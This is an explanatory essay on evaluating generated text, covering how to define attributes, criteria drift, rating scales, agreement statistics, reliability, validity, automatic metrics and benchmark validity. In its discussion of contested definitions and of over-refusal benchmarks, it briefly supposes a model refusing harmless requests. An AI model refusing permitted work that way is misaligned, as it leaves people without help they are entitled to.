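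Some of the taxonomy's definitions contain too little detail to use. Belz and colleagues avoid using the name of one attribute in the definition of another, to keep the attributes distinct. As a result, their definition of fluency is only "A better system is one that produces more fluent output". Researchers can learn from the taxonomy that fluency differs from grammaticality, but the definition doesn't help a rater who is unsure what fluency is, because it doesn't describe what to look for in the text.

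### From a broad idea to something raters can count

Wallach and colleagues describe how to reach a clear definition using a four-level framework, which they adapt from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people give a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which ties the word to things an observer could find. The next two levels are the instrument and the measurements it produces.

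Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every sense of "demean", so two raters could look for different things. The evaluator first chooses which groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She then picks a definition of demeaning text from the literature, for example that it has dehumanising or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

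It would be tempting to stop here and hand this definition to the raters, but "offensive associations" is nearly as open to interpretation as "demeaning". Wallach and colleagues therefore turn to fields such as sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns that an observer can recognise:

- equating a group with an animal, or calling for people to treat its members like animals
- equating a group with an object, or describing it as having an object's qualities
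- equating a group with a disease or disorder

Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. The definition also needs a rule for combining the counts, which here is addition. An answer that twice equates a group with an animal and once with a disease scores 3.

The rule for combining counts affects what the score means. Adding the counts treats every pattern as equally demeaning and can give a long answer a higher score than a short one that is more demeaning per line. Someone who thinks a call for mistreatment is worse than an insult has reason to reject this definition, even if the raters count accurately.

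The evaluator chooses raters, writes guidelines and runs pilot studies only after this. Wallach and colleagues separate the two stages because each involves a different kind of disagreement. People may disagree about meaning, such as whether demeaning text includes slurs, or about procedure, such as whether crowdworkers can reliably spot slurs.

The separation lets people without training in statistics or machine learning join the debate about meaning. In the example, a colleague who reads the list of patterns might notice that it leaves out common slurs. People with disabilities might add that it omits being called "inspirational", which they find demeaning. If the evaluator had gone straight from the broad idea to a trained classifier, the same people would have had to guess from its results what it treated as demeaning.

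Without an explicit definition, whoever labels the data decides what the attribute means. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define a stereotype only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding. Wallach and colleagues point out that people may disagree about whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. The benchmark scores do not show how each worker decided this.

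Attributes that sound technical require similar decisions. To measure regurgitation, in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data, the evaluator has to decide whether a match must be at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long or at least 50, and whether a translation counts. Regurgitation is central to several copyright disputes, so these decisions could favour one side.

### Do better definitions improve the scores?

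Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested how much definitions help people and models. They started with good texts, such as a summary of a conversation, and damaged each in 18 ways, for instance by adding spelling mistakes or changing a fact. Forty professional annotators then compared the damaged and original versions on 11 attributes. For each attribute, an annotator saw only one of several definitions, which ranged from little more than the name ("whether the target is fluent") to a detailed description with typical errors listed.

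In the table, consistency is the share of an item's four annotators who gave the most common answer, averaged across items. "Uncertain" never counts as the most common answer. The match rate is how often the most common answer was the one the researchers expected.

| Definition | Consistency | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.72 | 77% |
| Short | 0.85 | 86% |
| Standard | 0.88 | 90% |
| Detailed, with typical errors | 0.90 | 94% |
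| Standard, with a description of each score from 1 to 5 | 0.86 | 91% |

A short definition brought most of the improvement in consistency. Describing each score did not help further, perhaps because the annotators were comparing two texts and had no scores to give. The experiment used only four original texts, and the consistency figures are not corrected for chance, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Annotators did not always follow even a good definition. They tended to overlook repetition, although they were supposed to penalise it under the definition of fluency.

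Hu and colleagues also gave the definitions to three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation. GPT-3.5 gave almost the same scores whichever definition it received, which suggests that it relied mainly on the attribute's name. It also confused attributes. When the researchers changed a fact so that a summary contradicted its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its grammaticality score by an average of 2.8 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4 had similar problems, and explicit instructions to consider only the stated attribute brought small, inconsistent improvements.

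More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and left the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict. The model judge reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on answers from Gemma and 32.2% on answers from Llama, while random guessing would have reversed about half. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but the researchers checked them by hand, and faulty criteria are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Anyone who uses a model judge can run the same test on their own definitions.

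Researchers skip explicit definitions partly because they take a lot of work. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a model could write the first draft. They used OpenAI's o3, which is now well behind the best models, to define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Each definition consisted of patterns with blanks and a list of what could fill each blank. One pattern was text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hate expression] towards it.

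The researchers produced one draft of each definition with a single prompt. For a second draft, they had several instances of the model review the literature, play a panel of experts and criticise successive versions. They also converted definitions from two published papers into the same format. One expert per concept then spent about 15 hours scoring the three definitions from 1 to 5.

| Scores for the definition | Single prompt | Several instances | Published paper |
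|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: link to observable signs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: link to observable signs | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: fine distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The comparison is unfair to the published papers, which were not written for this format, and both experts co-authored the study. The low clarity scores are more informative. The main fault in the model's drafts was inconsistency. One draft defined a target group by a list of characteristics, then omitted some of them from the permitted values and added migration status, which was not on the list. The model also defined the category "race/ethnicity" circularly, as references to groups by race and ethnicity.

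A definition can also be precise enough for careful readers to agree on how to apply it and still fail to capture the attribute. One definition of emotional support, for example, was a search pattern for phrases such as "here for you". Any two assessors would agree on whether a text contains those words, but the phrases can appear in a callous reply and be missing from a kind one.

Agarwal and colleagues labeled the same texts under different definitions and calculated how well one set of labels predicted another. For digital empathy, knowing the labels from one definition removed at most 32% of the uncertainty about the labels from another. An evaluator who picks a different draft may therefore measure something quite different under the same name. The study did not test whether the drafts led to better annotations.

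### When people disagree about the concept

Some attributes are so controversial that any definition favors one side. For example, people disagree about whether "inspirational" is demeaning or a compliment, and a definition of demeaning language has to include it or leave it out. A vague definition can seem fairer because everyone can accept it. Agarwal and colleagues note that reviews of AI evaluations have often found weak definitions of contested concepts such as safety.

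Wallach and colleagues argue that measuring an abstract concept always means choosing some of its meanings over others. A vague definition leaves that choice to the raters or to the engineers who build the instrument, and other people can hardly see what they chose. This is a good argument for writing the definition down, but it doesn't settle who should decide what goes into it, since a company could publish an explicit definition that ignores everyone it affects.

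Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation covering women, people over 40 and people with disabilities gives other groups lower priority. If a developer uses the scores to suppress demeaning text, the model may also refuse to help members of the covered groups write about their own experiences.

When the parties can't agree on a definition, an evaluator can score the same outputs under each side's definition. If the models rank in the same order, the dispute doesn't affect the choice between them. If the order changes, the evaluator should report both results and explain which one she used. Wallach and colleagues recommend such comparisons, but warn that a difference in scores may come from the instruments rather than the definitions. Using the same raters and procedure for both definitions reduces that risk.

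### When criteria change during the evaluation

People often discover what they are looking for only after seeing some output. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine people who use language models at work tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and looks for automatic checks that match those grades. Nearly all judged how well a model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

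Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided that most would be enough. A rule against hashtags was also ambiguous. One participant did not want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the hash sign. The tool gave both of them a check for the hash sign, which was wrong for the participant who did not want "Nike" extracted.

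Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade output, but they work out their criteria by grading. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria in advance, and they doubt that more time would settle them, because new outputs keep raising new cases. About an hour with nine people is thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. Most of the participants were also working on a task they had not chosen, and someone who has run a product for a year may start with firmer criteria.

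Some of these changes are improvements. A person who notices that the hashtag rule has two readings can write a better rule. Relaxing "all" to "most" after seeing the model fall short is more suspect, because the person may just be fitting the standard to what the model can do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that participants also refined and added criteria after seeing output, often about formatting and readability, and raises the question of how far they were just reacting to those particular outputs. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of a similar tool, some participants made their criteria more precise while others broadened them.

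Newer tools make discovering criteria part of the evaluation. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) introduces Attune, which derives criteria by looking for what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest. Like the methods that infer attributes from votes, it can't reveal an attribute on which the outputs don't differ.

People may apply the same criteria differently from one occasion to the next. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would reappear. The reliability of the overall score was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Chance-corrected agreement between a person's two ratings of each attribute ranged from 0.63 for acceptability to 0.28 for clarity, though these estimates are imprecise.

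Despite the title, this is better evidence of noise than of drift, because the average rating changed no more than chance could explain. The weight participants gave each attribute in their overall judgment also stayed stable. They seem to have had steady priorities but trouble scoring the same idea consistently.

A much larger dataset does show a steady shift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million LMArena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters did not know which models they were judging and could choose a winner, declare a tie or vote that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later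 were harsher from their first vote.

However, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most people voted. Voters changed what they considered acceptable but not how they judged which answer was better. Harder questions may explain part of the rise, since the data did not include the questions' text, but the rise persisted when the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty. If a definition uses the word "acceptable" without saying what that requires, its meaning is therefore likely to change as models improve.

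To correct for this, Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate the monthly change and subtracted it from each model's results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An evaluator can do something similar by having raters rescore a fixed set of outputs in every round. If the scores for these outputs fall, the raters' standards have changed.

Evaluators can address criteria drift by revising the definition before the final evaluation. They can first have people grade a varied sample of outputs, preferably from several models so that the criteria aren't tailored to one. They can then rewrite the definition, perhaps as a rubric (a list of specific conditions to score separately), and regrade the sample. The final scores should come from new outputs that weren't used in the revisions. If those outputs reveal another gap in the definition, evaluators should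 record the change as a new version and avoid comparing its scores with the old ones.

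## When is an attribute measurable?

Assessors with a clear definition of an attribute can still produce worthless scores. A language model will return a number even if asked to rate the wisdom of a shopping list from 1 to 10, so a score alone doesn't show that an attribute has been measured. Scores measure an attribute only if the scale supports the arithmetic people do with it (scale type), repeated measurements give similar results (reliability), and the scores track that attribute and not something else (construct validity).

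### What the numbers on a scale mean

The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale in the 1940s.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which category something belongs to | The type of error in an answer, with 1 for factual and 2 for grammatical |
| Ordinal | Order, but not distance | A helpfulness rating from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Order and distance, without a true zero | A model's Elo-style rating, where a gap of 100 points always means the same odds of winning |
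| Ratio | Order and distance, with a true zero | The number of unsupported claims, where six is twice as many as three |

An average makes sense only on at least an interval scale, where equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the attribute. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, but researchers often average them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a review in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used such ratings. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites another review in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

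Suppose one model's two answers are rated 3 and 3, and another's are rated 1 and 5. Both models average 3. But if 1 means dangerous advice, 3 means adequate and 5 means excellent, most users would prefer the model with two adequate answers. The average doesn't reflect this preference because it treats the step from dangerous to adequate as equal to the step from adequate to excellent.

Average ratings can mislead even when the steps between ratings are equal, because ratings are rounded. A rater might value answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but report each value rounded up. If model A's answers are all worth 3.0, each gets a 3. If half of model B's answers are worth 1.1 and half are worth 4.1, they get 2s and 5s. Model A's answers are better on average (3.0 against 2.6), but model B has the higher average rating (3.5 against 3). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse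 a preference like this. It can happen only when the models' true averages are less than a point apart, but new systems are often only slightly better than old ones.

They also tested the standard method on stories by people and by GPT-3 models of four sizes. They predicted that annotators would prefer each of the three larger models to the next smaller one, prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and show no preference between human stories and the largest model's. Averaging ratings on a 1-to-5 scale confirmed only two of these five predictions. When annotators instead read samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one to the other, their answers confirmed all five. This is suggestive, but the new method changed the question as well as the scale, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from averaging.

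Some methodologists see little harm in averaging ratings. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports average ratings and cites several defences of doing so, one of which says researchers can use such statistics without fear of reaching the wrong conclusion. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) agrees with critics of averaging and recommends ordinal regression, a statistical model that uses the data to estimate the distances between points on a scale.

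An evaluator can often avoid the dispute by comparing, at each point on the scale, the share of each model's answers rated at that point or higher. If one model leads at every point, it will have the higher average no matter how far apart the points are. If the lead changes, as it does between the model with two 3s and the model with a 1 and a 5, the ranking depends on those distances, and she should report how many answers received each rating.

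### Do assessors agree more than chance would predict?

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected score for two raters, has a short formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters label 100 answers as harmful or harmless and agree on 90, kappa can still vary widely depending on how many of the answers are harmful.

| | Harmful answers are rare | Harmful answers are common |
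|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 5 | 45 |
| Both raters say harmless | 85 | 45 |
| Only rater A says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

When harmful answers are rare, each rater calls 10% of the answers harmful and 90% harmless. If they applied these labels at random, they would both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 0.82. The raters actually agree on 90% of the answers, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. When harmful answers are common, each rater splits the answers evenly between the two labels. Chance agreement falls to 0.50, and with the same 90% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

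Kappa can also be low in real data when raters agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged from the eyes of 60 dogs whether the dogs should breed. They agreed on 88% of cases for the left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because they rejected very few dogs. Rebalancing the data while keeping agreement at 88% raised kappa to 0.77.

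The low value reflects real disagreement about the rarer label. Kowalska and colleagues suggest calculating agreement separately for each label, as twice the number of cases where both raters used the label divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. The examiners' agreement was 94% on dogs that could breed but only 22% on dogs that should not. In the example with few harmful answers, agreement on "harmful" is 10 / 20, or 50%. An evaluator who wants to catch harmful answers should worry about that, even though the raters agree on 90% of answers overall.

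One adjusted version of kappa removes the effect of rare labels by doubling the observed agreement and subtracting 1. It gives 0.80 in both examples, which hides the raters' difficulty with harmful answers. It is better to report kappa alongside the agreement on each label and to avoid comparing kappas from datasets with very different shares of harmful answers.

Cohen's kappa requires two raters who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, explain that it handles any number of raters, missing ratings and all four types of scale. It starts from disagreement:

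alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On an ordinal scale, alpha treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, whereas the basic version of kappa treats both as complete disagreement. When two raters have labeled every item yes or no, the choice between alpha and kappa makes little difference. In the example with few harmful answers, alpha is 0.45.

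Krippendorff considers an alpha of at least 0.80 satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 enough for tentative conclusions, and anything lower unreliable. In *RECOM* (2026), three model judges scored answers to Reddit questions and reached an alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two model judges scored 100 sentence completions for "alignment" on a scale from 0 to 10 and reached only 0.63. A single judge scored that paper's main results, so small differences in those results deserve caution.

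*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that alpha doesn't separate systematic bias from random error, so a low alpha doesn't show why judges disagree. If one judge is always two points harsher, an evaluator can correct the scores, but if both judges are erratic, she needs better judges or a better definition of the attribute.

### How noise limits correlation

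Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, treats each score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from variation in the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Reliability depends on which models the evaluator scores as well as on the instrument. If the true scores of a varied group of models have a variance of 9 and the errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.9. If the same instrument, with the same error variance, scores a group of similar models whose true scores have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.5.

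*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a standard reliability statistic can mislead about how accurately a model marks answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct marks, and the model got 4.7% of them wrong. The statistic was 0.52 for the model's marks, but it was also 0.52 for the correct marks. In simulations with the model's error rate held constant, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

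The figure of 0.52 measures the set of answers rather than the judge. Error rates tell us more about the judge when the correct marks are available. The model accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient.

Reliability also helps show whether a difference between two models is meaningful. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, calculate the typical error in a score by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of (1 − reliability). For METEOR, a metric that matches words with a reference text, the standard deviation across models was 0.38 and the reliability was 0.966, which gives a typical error of 0.07. They conclude that a difference between two models smaller than this is of little interest. The threshold should arguably be higher, because both scores contain error.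 If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is about 0.10.

Noise also weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose an evaluator checks a metric with a reliability of 0.9 against human ratings with a reliability of 0.5. Even if both track exactly the same attribute, their expected correlation is only √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, so she would reject the metric if she required 0.80. An observed correlation of 0.60 would imply a true correlation of about 0.89.

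She could raise the limit by averaging several people's ratings. If their errors are independent, the average rating from four such raters has a reliability of 0.8, which raises the limit to 0.85.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. If the metric and the raters both favour long answers, their shared bias raises the correlation, and the correction for noise then exaggerates how well the metric works.

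### Evidence that a score reflects the attribute

Xiao and colleagues follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. For example, a word count is a valid way to check whether an answer meets a length limit, but not to judge how thorough it is. Evaluators can look for several kinds of evidence that a conclusion is valid.

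| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look sensible? | For fluency, asking whether the text reads smoothly looks sensible, but counting commas does not |
| Content | Does it cover every important part of the attribute? | A test of harmlessness that looks only for slurs would miss instructions for building a weapon |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same attribute? | Two methods of scoring a summary's consistency with its source should give similar results |
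| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other attributes? | Coherence scores should not merely duplicate relevance scores |
| Predictive | Does it predict later results that matter? | Code with high quality scores should need fewer repairs |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | A toxicity filter should not silence speakers of a dialect |

Face validity is the easiest kind to establish and the weakest, since many measures that look sensible fail. Convergent validity requires data. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared seven model judges' ratings with human ratings of the same summaries. The correlations were 0.55 to 0.75 for consistency with the source but only 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance. Noise in the human ratings could partly explain the lower correlations, so they don't prove that the models judge relevance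 badly.

Xiao and colleagues tested discriminant validity with news summaries from 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but each expert's coherence ratings also correlated with the same expert's relevance ratings at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts may not have separated the two attributes, or the models that wrote coherent summaries may also have written relevant ones.

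G-Eval, a model judge based on GPT-4, did worse. When the researchers told it to score coherence, its scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence and at 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and relevance each. With only 17 models to compare, though, a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

Correlations alone cannot show whether an assessor confuses two attributes or the attributes actually occur together. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by damaging one attribute and leaving the other intact. When Hu and colleagues altered a fact, for example, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for grammar.

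Consequential validity is the easiest to overlook because problems appear only once people use the scores. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites research on toxicity measures that ignored dialect and cultural context and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. A developer who used these measures to filter training data would remove harmless text by those groups, and the resulting model might handle their language worse.

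### Do BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity fit their attributes?

Bhattacharjya and colleagues pair coherence with BLEU or ROUGE and fluency with perplexity. These pairings are weak, even though all three metrics give precise, repeatable numbers.

BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a reference text, usually written by a person. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also appear in the reference. It combines the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE usually calculates the share of the reference that appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts two-word sequences.

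Coherence is a different matter. One of the definitions that Hu and colleagues tested is whether a text's sentences are organised and connected logically. Take this reference: "Mara lost her keys. She searched the car. They were under the seat." Suppose one model puts the three sentences in reverse order, and another writes: "Mara couldn't find her keys. After a search of her car, she spotted them beneath the seat." In their basic forms, the metrics give these scores:

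| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentences in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| The coherent paraphrase | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0 |

All three metrics give the jumbled story a higher score than the paraphrase, even though the jumbled story begins with "They were under the seat" before the reader knows what "they" are. The paraphrase scores zero on BLEU because it shares no run of three words with the reference. That is harsher than usual, since BLEU is meant for whole collections of translations, where some longer runs nearly always match. But word overlap measures similarity to one particular text, and a larger collection doesn't solve that problem.

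Similarity can still be useful when good answers closely resemble one another, as in the translation of a simple sentence. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) reports that the correlation between automatic metrics and human judgments varies with the task and the subject area. An evaluator who wants to use BLEU or ROUGE therefore needs evidence that the metric correlates with human judgments on her own task.

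Researchers have had trouble finding a better metric for coherence partly because they disagree about what it is. *What is Wrong with Language Models that Can Not Tell a Story?* (2022) reviewed 23 papers on text generation. Ten evaluated coherence, but there were at least three main approaches and no consensus. Fluency was better defined and easier to measure automatically.

Perplexity is a more reasonable match for fluency. A language model gives each word in the text a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Ungrammatical text tends to get low probabilities, so its perplexity is usually high.

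Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, which is an imperfect guide to fluency. If an output repeats the same sentence twenty times, the model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly and the perplexity falls, although no reader would call the text well written. A striking metaphor or a rare surname raises perplexity even when the text is fluent. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same model.

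Two other pairings in the survey have similar problems. BERT score, which the survey lists for relevance, matches words by their meaning in context and so recognises paraphrases that ROUGE misses. But it too measures similarity to a reference, and "the drug is safe in pregnancy" can score highly against "the drug is unsafe in pregnancy". Accuracy, which the survey lists for ambiguity, lacks even face validity, because a clear answer can still be wrong.

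### Attributes that a program can check

A program can check some attributes without human judgment, such as whether an answer stays under 200 words, a file follows a required format, or code passes a set of tests. The results are highly reliable, and the measurement scale is rarely a problem because the share of outputs that pass is a true proportion.

A length limit comes closest to ideal measurement because length is itself a count. The evaluator has to make small choices, such as whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two, but then has nothing left to infer. Tests of code, by contrast, sample only a few of the situations that the code might face, so a program can pass them all and still fail in another situation. This gap in content validity explains why some of the fixes that the maintainers rejected in METR's study passed the tests but didn't work.

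Exact matching marks an answer correct only if it is identical to a stored label. If the label is "Paris" and the model writes "The answer is Paris", the answer is marked wrong. The score therefore depends partly on whether the model follows formatting instructions.

The format of models' answers can affect how they rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its model rankings with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.25 on the four benchmarks that matched free-form answers with a label, and 0.74 on the other ten. HELM had first shown the models examples of correct answers, while Desai and colleagues had not, and they think the resulting differences in format probably caused the lower correlation. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets. Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking a sample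 of the failures by hand or by scoring format separately.

### What benchmark papers report about validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark creators justify their measurements. They searched the proceedings of six major conferences from 2018 to 2024, used a model to discard irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts read the rest. They kept 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

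| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Use exact matching for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| Use exact matching only | 40.7% |
| Use a model judge for at least some scores | 17.1% |
| Use human ratings for at least some scores | 13.0% |
| Report uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
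| Compare the benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35.2% |

More than three-quarters of the papers define what they measure, a larger share than Howcroft and colleagues found for human ratings of text. But the experts considered nearly half of these definitions (47.8%) contested, including those of harmlessness. A contested definition makes clear what its author means by a term, but readers who define the term differently can't assume the score measures what they mean by it.

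The lack of statistics is harder to excuse. Five-sixths of the papers did not help readers judge whether one model's lead over another was more than noise, although the calculation is often simple. A benchmark's creators can estimate uncertainty from the number of questions alone.

The 53.4% figure for construct validity is probably too high. It includes papers that used realistic tasks and papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Both are reasons to expect validity, but neither shows that the scores track the attribute. Many papers also used questions chosen for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

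The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released outside the conferences, and everything published since 2024.

### Do benchmarks of the same attribute agree?

Desai and colleagues tested convergent and discriminant validity directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, with four groups for capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven for safety, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

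If the labels were accurate, benchmarks with the same label would rank models similarly, and benchmarks with different labels would agree less. The capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with one another, but they often agreed just as well with those labelled "knowledge".

Desai and colleagues' result means that a ranking on one of these benchmarks adds little to a ranking on another. It doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. A larger or better-trained model may improve at both together, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability.

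The safety benchmarks often failed the first half of the test. Within the groups for bias, refusal and safety detection, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model does well, even though another might rank it near the bottom. But the groups are broad, and prejudice in a story may have little to do with prejudice in a hiring decision, so the benchmarks could each be valid for something narrower, for which a name like "bias" is too vague.

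Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label. When benchmarks were grouped only by whether a model judge scored them, a shared label no longer predicted similar rankings. The effects of format and subject are hard to separate, because refusal benchmarks with free-form answers tend to use model judges. Even so, an evaluator who finds two attributes correlated should check whether the same kind of assessor scored both.

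Benchmarks for over-refusal, which test whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests, looked more distinct. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on these, but both kinds may measure a single tendency to refuse, scored in opposite directions. Evaluators still need both, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on refusal alone.

The clearest mismatch involved BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because of gender bias or because it reasons poorly. The models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often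 report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so an apparent improvement in fairness may just be an improvement in reasoning.

BBQ has a separate bias score, which developers report less often. Desai and colleagues released their data, so the creators of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

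## What can human feedback measure, and where does it mislead?

Evaluators rely on people for most attributes that a program can't check. They also use human ratings to test automatic metrics and model judges, so mistakes in the ratings can spread to both. The forms of human feedback differ in what they measure.

| Form of feedback | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which answer people like better overall | Why they like it, and whether either answer is good enough |
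| Ratings of separate attributes | Where an answer is strong or weak | Whether the raters really judged the attributes separately |
| Expert grading | Mistakes that take training to notice | Whether ordinary users find the answer useful |
| Written comments | Concerns that the evaluator didn't think to ask about | Influences that the writer is unaware of |
| Clicks and other behaviour | Reactions of real users in large numbers | The reason for the reaction, and the views of people who didn't click |

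Choosing between two answers is quick, and people often find it easier than scoring a single answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) compared the two methods with 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, following instructions that specified how precise, complete and nuanced to be. The lawyers compared answers in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored each answer against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

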